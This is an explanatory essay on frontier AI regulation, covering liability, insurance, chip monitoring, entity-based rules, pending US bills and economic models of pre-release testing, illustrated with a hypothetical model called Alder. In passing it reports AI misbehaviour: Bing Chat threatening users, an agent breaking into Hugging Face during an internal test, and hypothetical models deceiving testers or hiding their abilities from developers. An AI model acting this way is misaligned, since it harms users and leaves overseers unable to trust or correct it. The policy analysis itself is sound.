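Howell's evidence that waiting is safe is thinner. She cited a Stanford count of 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often AI is used. But a count of everyday failures is very weak evidence of the odds of a disaster that has never happened. Her own distinction between risk and uncertainty is a reason not to infer one from the other.

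Howell accepts that when a genuine catastrophe is possible and nobody knows its probability, a technology should be kept off the market once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Anderljung and colleagues could agree, but they differ from Howell over whether frontier models have reached that point, or will reach it before anyone notices.

### Making companies pay

Liability suits this approach because it doesn't require a regulator to foresee anything. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers itself.

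The incentive weakens when a disaster would cost more than the company has. Using the earlier symbols, society gains from a precaution if p × H > C. If A is the most the company could pay, the company gains only if

p × min(H, A) > C

where min(H, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a month's delay to Alder's release would cost $40 million and prevent a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million, so the delay is worth more than twelve times its cost. But suppose the developer would go bankrupt after paying $3 billion. Its expected liability is then only $30 million, and it does better by releasing Alder immediately. The triage firm's case is different, because even a dozen lawsuits over missed heart attacks might be within its means.

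Insurance normally fills part of this gap, and insurers have often made industries safer. As CSIS recounts, American fire insurers founded the association behind the country's fire codes in 1896, and car insurers paid for the institute whose crash ratings shaped vehicle design. But many insurers are leaving the market for AI coverage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. OpenAI reportedly has coverage of up to about $300 million, 0.6% of the cost of the hypothetical disaster above.

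Their reasons are much the same difficulties that regulators face. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards exist, and they have few past losses from which to estimate the risk. They also can't spread the risk across clinics as they can with fire, because a bad update to Alder would affect every clinic using the tool on the same day.

Victims also have trouble, because a patient would have to trace the mistake through the clinic, the software firm and the developer, and the developer's contract may limit what it owes the other two. Howard would not hold the developer liable even if the patient succeeded. He argues, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them.

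Howell's fund would compensate people when a bankrupt developer could not. But it would not make companies more careful unless it charged reckless ones more, and to set those charges it would need the information that private insurers lack. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims, and that Congress prepare a public backstop for the largest losses, like the one for nuclear accidents. Liability would then depend on inspections and standards set beforehand.

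### Whether anyone can check what others are building

Koonin argues mainly that AI development in other countries would be hard to monitor. Nuclear controls have partly succeeded because a bomb programme needs enrichment plants and rare materials, which satellites can spot and inspectors can count. Biological weapons are harder to find, but DNA suppliers can screen orders, and a government that vaccinated its population before an attack would leave traces. Koonin sees nothing comparable in AI. Anyone can buy the chips, model weights can be sent across borders in seconds, and an outside observer can't distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from forecasting the weather.

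He adds that states would cheat even if inspectors could catch some of them. Governments have repeatedly missed or abandoned their climate targets, and AI offers military advantages as well as economic ones. Democracies would mostly comply in public view, while authoritarian governments could treat compliance as optional. A treaty meant to restrain authoritarian governments would then hold back their democratic competitors.

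Giving up more capable AI would also be unpopular at home. Most countries' citizens lost little they would miss when their governments gave up nuclear weapons, but without more capable AI they could face slower drug development and worse cancer diagnosis. Koonin doubts that any government could resist pressure from doctors, farmers and software developers who wanted the benefits.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, disputes the claim that there is nothing to inspect. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model is also far smaller than those Belfield wants to monitor. Belfield projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and about five gigawatts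 of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, so a government would struggle to hide it in a bunker.

Belfield describes one way to monitor the chips without reading a company's data. An auditor sends a coded challenge to chips at random, and a chip that is busy with a large computation replies late. The auditor can then ask why a data centre with no reported training run is doing so much computation. Countries that refused such checks would not be allowed to import the best chips.

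A slow reply doesn't show what a chip is doing, and a legal training run can still produce a dangerous model. Belfield also concedes that the plan becomes much less attractive if bigger runs stop producing better models, algorithms improve sharply, or developers learn to spread training across many places. Howard argued in 2023 that volunteers could pool the graphics cards in their gaming computers. Monitoring chips therefore looks workable for the very largest training runs, but much less so for training a small model to imitate a large one.

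The problem is smaller within a single country, since the American government, for example, can send an inspector to a company in California. Koonin worries that the company might move abroad or publish its model. Banks can't escape their supervisors as easily, because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. If Belfield is right, controlling access to advanced chips could give governments similar leverage over AI developers.

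The politics have also shifted since Koonin wrote in June. He thought that Americans objected to particular uses of AI, not to being at the frontier. But in a September poll 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and a group called Irreplaceable has since launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, AP reported in December. Koonin may still be right about long pauses, because it is easier to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast than to give up a new medicine. His point is weaker against duties that require almost no sacrifice from the public, such as protecting model weights from theft.

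Koonin does support some rules on development. He would require frontier laboratories in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open the records in confidence to a government body that could demand fixes. He warns that such paperwork can become an empty exercise, and says it would show the government what American companies are doing without slowing anyone else. He would also pursue narrow treaties, for example on AI designed to develop biological weapons, and spend more on defences. His disagreement with Amodei is over whether the government should have the power to stop a model.

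### The Trump administration's position

The US administration's documents reflect much of this reasoning. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress not to create a new federal AI rulemaking body. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, with industry-led standards. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but they could not regulate AI development, which the framework describes as inherently interstate and important to foreign policy.

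NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* objects that this is a good reason for the federal government to regulate development, but the framework stops the states from doing so without having anyone else do it. The framework also recommends that states not penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. If a gang attacked a hospital with Alder's help, a state could prosecute the gang but could not penalise the developer for the gang's crime, even if the developer's safeguards were poor. That would reduce the pressure that advocates of use rules expect liability to put on developers.

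Executive Order 14409 followed in June. Under its voluntary scheme, developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or clearance for the development or release of new models. Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The administration has been less consistent in practice, as its export-control order against Anthropic's models showed.

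On 29 September President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. Later that day he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) report. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. The monitoring covers alignment, cyber, biological and chemical dangers during both training and deployment, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

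Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. For now, if an auditor found that Alder had learned to deceive its testers, the finding would go to a committee of the developer's own board, and the company would decide whether to continue training.

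## The case for regulating the company and keeping options open

The accord that Trump signed in September applies to whole companies rather than to particular models or uses, but only if they consent. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan recommend a compulsory version in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the few firms that build the most advanced AI and give rules on models and uses a smaller role.

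Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that rules on how AI is used come too late for faults that begin in training, such as deception. They add that such rules can impose paperwork on a very wide range of AI users. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer who drafted a job advertisement with a language model might have had to write an assessment.

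They also doubt that a law can reliably identify dangerous models. The amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to its abilities, and a law that named dangerous properties directly would discourage companies from testing for them. For example, if the law applied only to models that deceive their developers, a company that found deception in its model would become subject to the law, and it could avoid this by not testing.

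### A trigger based on spending

Their sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A bank that spent $2 billion on fraud-detection software would therefore not be covered.

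Suppose Alder's developer spent $700 million last year and plans to spend $1.2 billion this year. The law would already cover the company, even if it hadn't started training Alder. If its engineers found a way to train Alder with a tenth of the computation, the law would still cover the company. Regulators would also avoid some awkward questions about compute, such as whether to count a training run that failed halfway, because the company's spending includes what it paid for the failed run.

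Regulating the company would lead to disputes about accounting. A large technology company would have to say which engineers and data centres worked on its most advanced models and which worked on its search engine. It might also divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Banking law, for example, has tests for whether companies are under common control. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so a sudden reorganisation at one of them would be easy to notice.

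The $1 billion figure is an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on computation, or combine a spending test with a model test. The authors expect any such threshold to need fewer revisions than a technical one, because companies' budgets change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators to follow.

Advocates of regulating the company take finance as their main precedent. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which makes sense because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous if something goes wrong at the company. But a bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the institution and set different requirements according to its size.

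A hosted model is more like the bank account than the pill. Alder's developer can change the model, connect it to new tools or relax its filters at any time, and attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. The comparison fails for open weights, because nothing a company does after publishing them affects the copies. The drug regulator's method of checking a product before release fits them better.

### Risks that belong to no single model

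Some dangers come from how a developer runs its company rather than from the properties of any one model. A developer might protect Alder's weights but leave the algorithm it used to train Alder on a poorly secured server. A foreign government that stole the algorithm could build powerful models of its own. The developer might also fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that monitor its AI. Or it might quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both mistakes.

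Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could query the weaker model. A rule that applied only above a capability or compute threshold would miss the weaker model. It might also miss a system in which dozens of small models divide up a task and work on it in parallel.

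A company-wide rule avoids the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, a problem the EU already faces because its AI Act regulates general-purpose models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, Alder's developer could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions between those dates. Its legal duties would be the same whether engineers called a modified Alder "Alder 2" or an update.

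The case for regulating the company leaves open how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree with each other about that, and their framework could allow anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that the government should regulate AI lightly now but prepare to regulate it much more strictly if necessary. The paper assumes that AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

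Supporters of regulating AI companies while keeping options open cite nuclear weapons as an example against both usual positions, that AI should be left unregulated and that it needs detailed rules now. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear bombs, so some technologies need regulation. But detailed rules on nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing them. Governments are bad at predicting how technology will develop. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

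Their programme would begin by having developers publish what they safely could and send more sensitive material to a government office in confidence. The Biden administration proposed confidential reports of this kind, and Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have required one email every few months from each of about five companies. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. The government would also set voluntary security standards, and a federal law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. California's SB 53 protects such employees only if their work involves catastrophic risk, so it would not cover an Alder engineer on another team who noticed something alarming.

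The government also needs people who can understand the reports. Winter and Bullock suggest better pay, faster hiring and a reserve of private-sector experts for officials to call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

Finally, they want laws that officials can adjust. A legislature could write a conditional rule that applies only if a certain danger appears, or let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition.

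The plan is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend on it. They argue that governments should commit almost any amount of money, effort and political capital, since even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would be worth it. This argument is more persuasive for money than for political capital. Congress passes few laws, so it can't pass every promising one, and a fight over one AI bill can use up the time for another.

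Winter and Bullock's programme also leaves out broader emergency powers, which one might expect to matter most. They decided against recommending these powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company over a contract negotiation. They acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. Their programme would therefore make officials much better at recognising that Alder was dangerous, but would do less to help them stop it.

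### Rules that produce evidence

Many opponents of early regulation say that lawmakers should wait for evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that early rules should generate that evidence.

They distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what companies may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutritional information is process regulation. Ignorance about AI can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require similar disclosures from AI companies immediately.

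Waiting may not give regulators the evidence they need, because the companies hold most of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining which technical choices had caused it. Companies also have a reason not to write down the dangers they find, since those documents can be used against them in court. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a system is safe. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

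Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, records of computing resources, shutdown procedures and incident reports. In their February 2025 comparison, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

They defend compute thresholds for this limited purpose. If a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, which is a small burden for a clearer view of the industry. That answers the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, whose developer would not have to report it.

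Companies may also fear that paperwork will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues accept that it could, but only if the evidence it produces persuades lawmakers, which they see as the purpose of gathering it.

### How far the law has adopted these ideas

California and New York have enacted laws that mostly require disclosure. In Congress, the leading proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July. Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June.

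| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
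| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same published documents | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations; stricter tiers at $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months, with revenue tests | Report on each new model; in the higher tiers, a safety framework, yearly audits and a licensed verifier | 72 hours | In committee; sponsor revising it |
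| Anthropic's framework | Training above 10²⁵ operations, plus AI revenue above $500 million a year or research spending above $1 billion a year | Safety framework, risk reports every six months, independent evaluation, security programme | 15 days | Proposal only |

All four combine a test of the model with a test of the company. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea because its higher tiers depend on research spending. However, its $1 billion threshold is a three-year total, so a company could reach it by spending about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure.

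Alder's developer would be in the middle tier if it spent $300 million two years ago, $700 million last year and $1.2 billion this year, a total of $2.2 billion. It would have to write a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. The U.S. House bill would also require it to send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

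Licensed verifiers, not the auditor, would judge whether the framework was any good. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire them. A verifier would have to judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The two experts on Alder could not agree on this calculation. Licensing verifiers would not give them the missing probabilities, although a verifier with constant access to the company's records might narrow the disagreement.

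The bill includes the emergency power that Winter and Bullock left out. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The limits on this power are meant to prevent abuse. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a prompt hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court.

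Anthropic's framework would give the government less discretion. In one version, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not rely on its own assessment of the danger, and it might have to ask a court to impose the remedy. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the government would depend on evaluators, and Anthropic says a mature evaluation industry does not currently exist.

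Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of the others, and even GPT-4 would probably have crossed it. The company test, rather than the compute threshold, keeps the number of regulated developers small. Under the framework, an agency would review the criteria every year, and a test of capability might eventually replace the compute threshold.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, conflicted with radical optionality in one respect, because it would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. Winter and Bullock oppose giving up state laws before a federal replacement exists, though they accept replacing them one for one. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised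 text had not appeared by the end of November.

### Dangerous models below the line

Suppose Birch, a firm of 40 people with a budget of $60 million, downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on virology papers. The new model turns out to be very good at explaining how to make a virus more contagious, and Birch publishes the model.

Neither Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute nor Anthropic's framework would cover Birch, however much computation the model used. The FRONTIER Act might, because it counts the original training run together with any later training. If the downloaded model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, Birch could fall into the lowest tier, where it would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents but would not need a safety framework or audit. If the original training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and Birch added little, the bill would not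 apply.

Winter and Bullock give a real example of how quickly a financial threshold can become outdated. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. This is weaker evidence against an annual spending test, because the $6 million figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and earlier models. But a firm like Birch could benefit from all that work without paying for it.

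Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves and admit they have no very good answer. If dangerous abilities spread to a manageable number of smaller firms, lawmakers could write separate company rules for them. If the abilities spread much further, governments might consider restricting who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, and the second half of Anthropic's framework likewise recommends public investment to make biological and cyberattacks harder. Howard, on the opposite side of the debate, reached a similar remedy, so defence is one of the few measures that don't depend on settling where to draw the regulatory line.

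The U.S. House bill would make the problem worse because officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This reassures small companies that a regulator won't extend the law to them later. But if models like Birch's proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another statute, causing the delay that flexible definitions are supposed to avoid.

### Whether warning comes, and whether legislatures act

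In July 2026 Congress got the kind of warning that a strategy of waiting depends on. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June draft, appeared the same day.

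The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The OpenAI agent was using an unreleased model, and the breach began during an internal test. Legislators responded quickly to the warning, but they regulated the release of systems when the problem was internal use.

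Neither bill had become law by the end of November. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September, after the heads of the leading laboratories had called for slower development, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. At the time, the House had one week of business left before the midterm elections.

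Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress, where bills that don't pass before the new session begins in January will lapse. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain with a Republican president. States can also meet federal resistance. A Utah bill with thresholds like California's cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

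Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, and argue that blocking state laws would therefore leave a gap for years. The same figure counts against any plan that relies on Congress to act after a warning. Their best reply is that Congress should create the institutions beforehand, so that agencies can respond without a new statute.

The FRONTIER Act's deadlines support the case for preparing early. If it became law on 1 March 2027, officials would have until 28 August to write the main rules. Companies in the middle tier would need safety frameworks and would have to hire their first auditors by 1 March 2028. If the government licensed the first verifier on the day it finished the rules, the largest companies would still have until late August 2028 to hire one. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would then spend about a year and a half getting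 ready.

Keeping options open also assumes that a danger will be visible for long enough to respond to it. Sometimes it has been. Anthropic learned early enough to stage Mythos Preview's release that the model could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. But a company that released a new model every two months would release three between the six-monthly reports in Anthropic's framework, although it would also have to publish documentation when releasing a more capable one. If a model hid its abilities from its developer, or a thief copied it unnoticed, there might be no report at all. The government would then have only the powers it already held, and in 2026 the strongest one it had used was the export-control order against Anthropic's models.

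## When to test first and when to learn from use

Waiting for a warning works only if the warning comes while there is still time to act. Economists have studied this condition since the 1970s, first for decisions about wilderness and later for medicines, mergers and AI. Their work helps show when a government should require tests before a product launches, and when it should allow the launch, monitor the results and order a withdrawal if necessary.

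### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that people could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much the untouched land will be worth, though people will learn more with time.

Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in each of two decades, or $20 million in all if the government builds it now. If the valley survives, it will be worth either nothing or $36 million in the second decade, with even odds, for an average of $18 million. Building now is better than committing to preserve the valley, but waiting ten years to learn the valley's value is better than either. The government can then build the dam and earn $10 million if the valley is worthless, or keep the valley if it is worth $36 million, for an average of $23 million.

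A government that waited ten years and learned nothing would keep the valley and expect only $18 million. The extra $5 million is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

Publishing Alder's weights is like building the dam, while running Alder as a hosted service for a year keeps open the choice of whether to publish them. But the year is valuable only if somebody uses it to learn something. Amodei wanted extra time in 2026, but not in 2023, for the same reason.

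Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that people can learn about the valley without building the dam. But some facts about a product become known only when people use it.

### When only use reveals the harm

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study this opposite case in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. One of their examples is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European regulators approved in 2014. Six years later the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour. In 2014 the regulators had to guess how the two companies would behave together, and they could check the guess only by letting the merger happen.

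Suppose a merger is equally likely to benefit society by $100 million a year or harm it by $150 million a year, and its effects last two years. The expected loss is $25 million a year, so a regulator who had to make a permanent decision would block it. Now suppose the regulator can observe the effects for a year and then break up the company if they are harmful. The expected loss in the first year is still $25 million. In the second year, there is an even chance of either a $100 million gain or the cost of the break-up. Allowing the merger is worthwhile if the break-up costs less than $50 million.

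Ottaviani and Wickelgren's general result is that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount. Option value now favors permission, because allowing the activity produces the information.

Two complications make this less attractive. The threat of a later reversal can deter companies from projects that would have benefited everyone. Companies can also deliberately make reversal harder. Facebook began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make a break-up harder. Alder's developer could likewise encourage hospitals and payroll firms to depend on its model until officials were afraid to switch it off.

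### Liability and safety standards

A government can also let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this approach, liability, with safety regulation on four grounds: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability is cheap to run if accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm.

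Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives a numerical example in which an accident might do $10,000 of harm at one company and $100,000 at another. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard makes every company spend $86.12 on precautions, which is too much for the safest companies and too little for the most dangerous.

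If companies have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than this standard. The best policy then combines liability with a lower standard of $70, since the fear of lawsuits makes most companies spend more than that anyway. If companies have only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability alone does worse than the standard. The standard should then stay at $86.12, and adding liability doesn't improve the result.

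Shavell's result therefore supports different rules for different AI companies. The firm that sells the triage tool could probably pay for its mistakes and knows its product well, so liability and a modest standard may be enough. A frontier developer couldn't pay for a $50 billion disaster, which strengthens the case for a binding standard.

However, the model depends on somebody knowing the risk. Companies know how much harm they could cause, and in an extension the regulator knows something they don't, as a government with secret intelligence about bioweapons might. But perhaps neither Alder's developer nor the regulator knows how dangerous Alder is.

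### Approving, watching and withdrawing

In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), a product is either good or bad for society, and everyone starts out not knowing which but can learn. Testing before launch costs money but harms nobody, and each result raises or lowers confidence that the product is good. After launch, information is free, but a bad product does damage for as long as it stays on sale.

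The best policy has three cut-offs. To use illustrative numbers, an agency might reject a new drug if its confidence in the drug falls below 30%, approve it at 90%, and continue trials in between. After approval, it might withdraw the drug only if confidence fell below 40%. A product can therefore stay on sale with evidence that would not have been good enough to launch it.

Without regulation or liability, the company in this model would launch its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it doesn't bear the damage. Making the company pay for harm gives it the right incentives if it captures nearly all of the product's benefit. If much of the benefit goes to others, liability discourages useful testing, so the government does better to approve products itself, under fairly lenient standards, and protect the maker from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues cite Covid-19 vaccines as an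 example, since several governments promised their manufacturers legal protection.

This somewhat supports Howell's view that society should share the risks of widely beneficial AI. But Henry and colleagues would replace liability with official approval before launch, which Howell would mostly avoid.

Their result assumes that withdrawing a product stops the harm. They acknowledge that if the damage comes in a single event, it has already happened by the time anyone can withdraw the product. Aircraft crashes are an example. American regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, whereas a new drug takes an average of twelve years from its first laboratory tests to approval. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and grounding the rest could only prevent further crashes.

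Companies also need a reason to look for harms. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a company that divides a fixed budget between making its product work and investigating its harms. The regulator can act only after launch. It can investigate, fine the company for proven harm, or sometimes ban the product without proof. Banning without proof is efficient only when the expected harm is very large. Whichever of the two can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating.

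When these powers lead the regulator to the right decision after launch, the company has no reason to investigate beforehand. If the regulator would tolerate a product of unknown harm, a company that measures the harm only exposes itself to a fine. If the regulator would ban the product, the company could escape the ban by revealing the harm, but the fine would take all of its profit. Figueroa and colleagues assume that officials can't act earlier and that nobody can easily modify the product. These assumptions fit published weights better than a hosted service. Their model doesn't include a legal duty to test before release, but such a duty would be one way to get the investigations that fines and bans fail to encourage.

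### Adopting a technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after learning that they harm pupils. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

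Sectors should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster is initially 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

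Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

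In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if officials could set a different rate for each sector. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman see a similar approach in the EU's treatment of high-risk uses. Their work mainly supports rules on use and offers little support for limits on training, because the technology in their model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it.

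They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that if use produces information, there is more reason to experiment early in a few sectors. Learning from the absence of disaster is slow in any case. On their figures, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% chance only to about 8%. A developer that replaces its model every few months will never have a record that long for any one model, and a safe year with Alder is weak evidence about a successor with new abilities.

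### An illustration: testing Alder before release

A simple calculation combines the main considerations. All the numbers are illustrative. If Alder is safe, releasing it is worth B. There is a probability p that it is dangerous, in which case it causes a loss L. The authorities withdraw it when they notice the harm, but by then a share q of the loss is permanent. The rest is reversible, so the calculation ignores it. Immediate release is worth, on average,

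(1 − p)B − pqL

A test misses a dangerous model with probability m and raises a false alarm about a safe one with probability f. Waiting for the result costs a share d of the benefit, and the developer abandons any model that fails. Testing first is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)(1 − d)B − pmqL

Subtracting one from the other shows that testing first is better when

p(1 − m)qL > (1 − p)B[1 − (1 − f)(1 − d)]

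The left side is the permanent loss that the test prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit lost to delays and false alarms.

Suppose B is $100 million, p is 2%, m is 30% and f is 10%. If delay costs half the benefit, the right side is 0.98 × 100 × 0.55, or $53.9 million. The test prevents 1.4% of the permanent loss on average, so testing is worthwhile only if qL exceeds $3.85 billion. If delay costs a tenth of the benefit, that threshold falls to $1.33 billion.

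In this example, even a perfect test, with no misses or false alarms, that delays deployment long enough to lose half the benefit is justified only if the permanent loss is above $2,450 million. The quick, imperfect test is better than the perfect one until the permanent loss reaches about $5,060 million. The real values of m, f and d have to be estimated from evidence, and changing them can reverse the answer.

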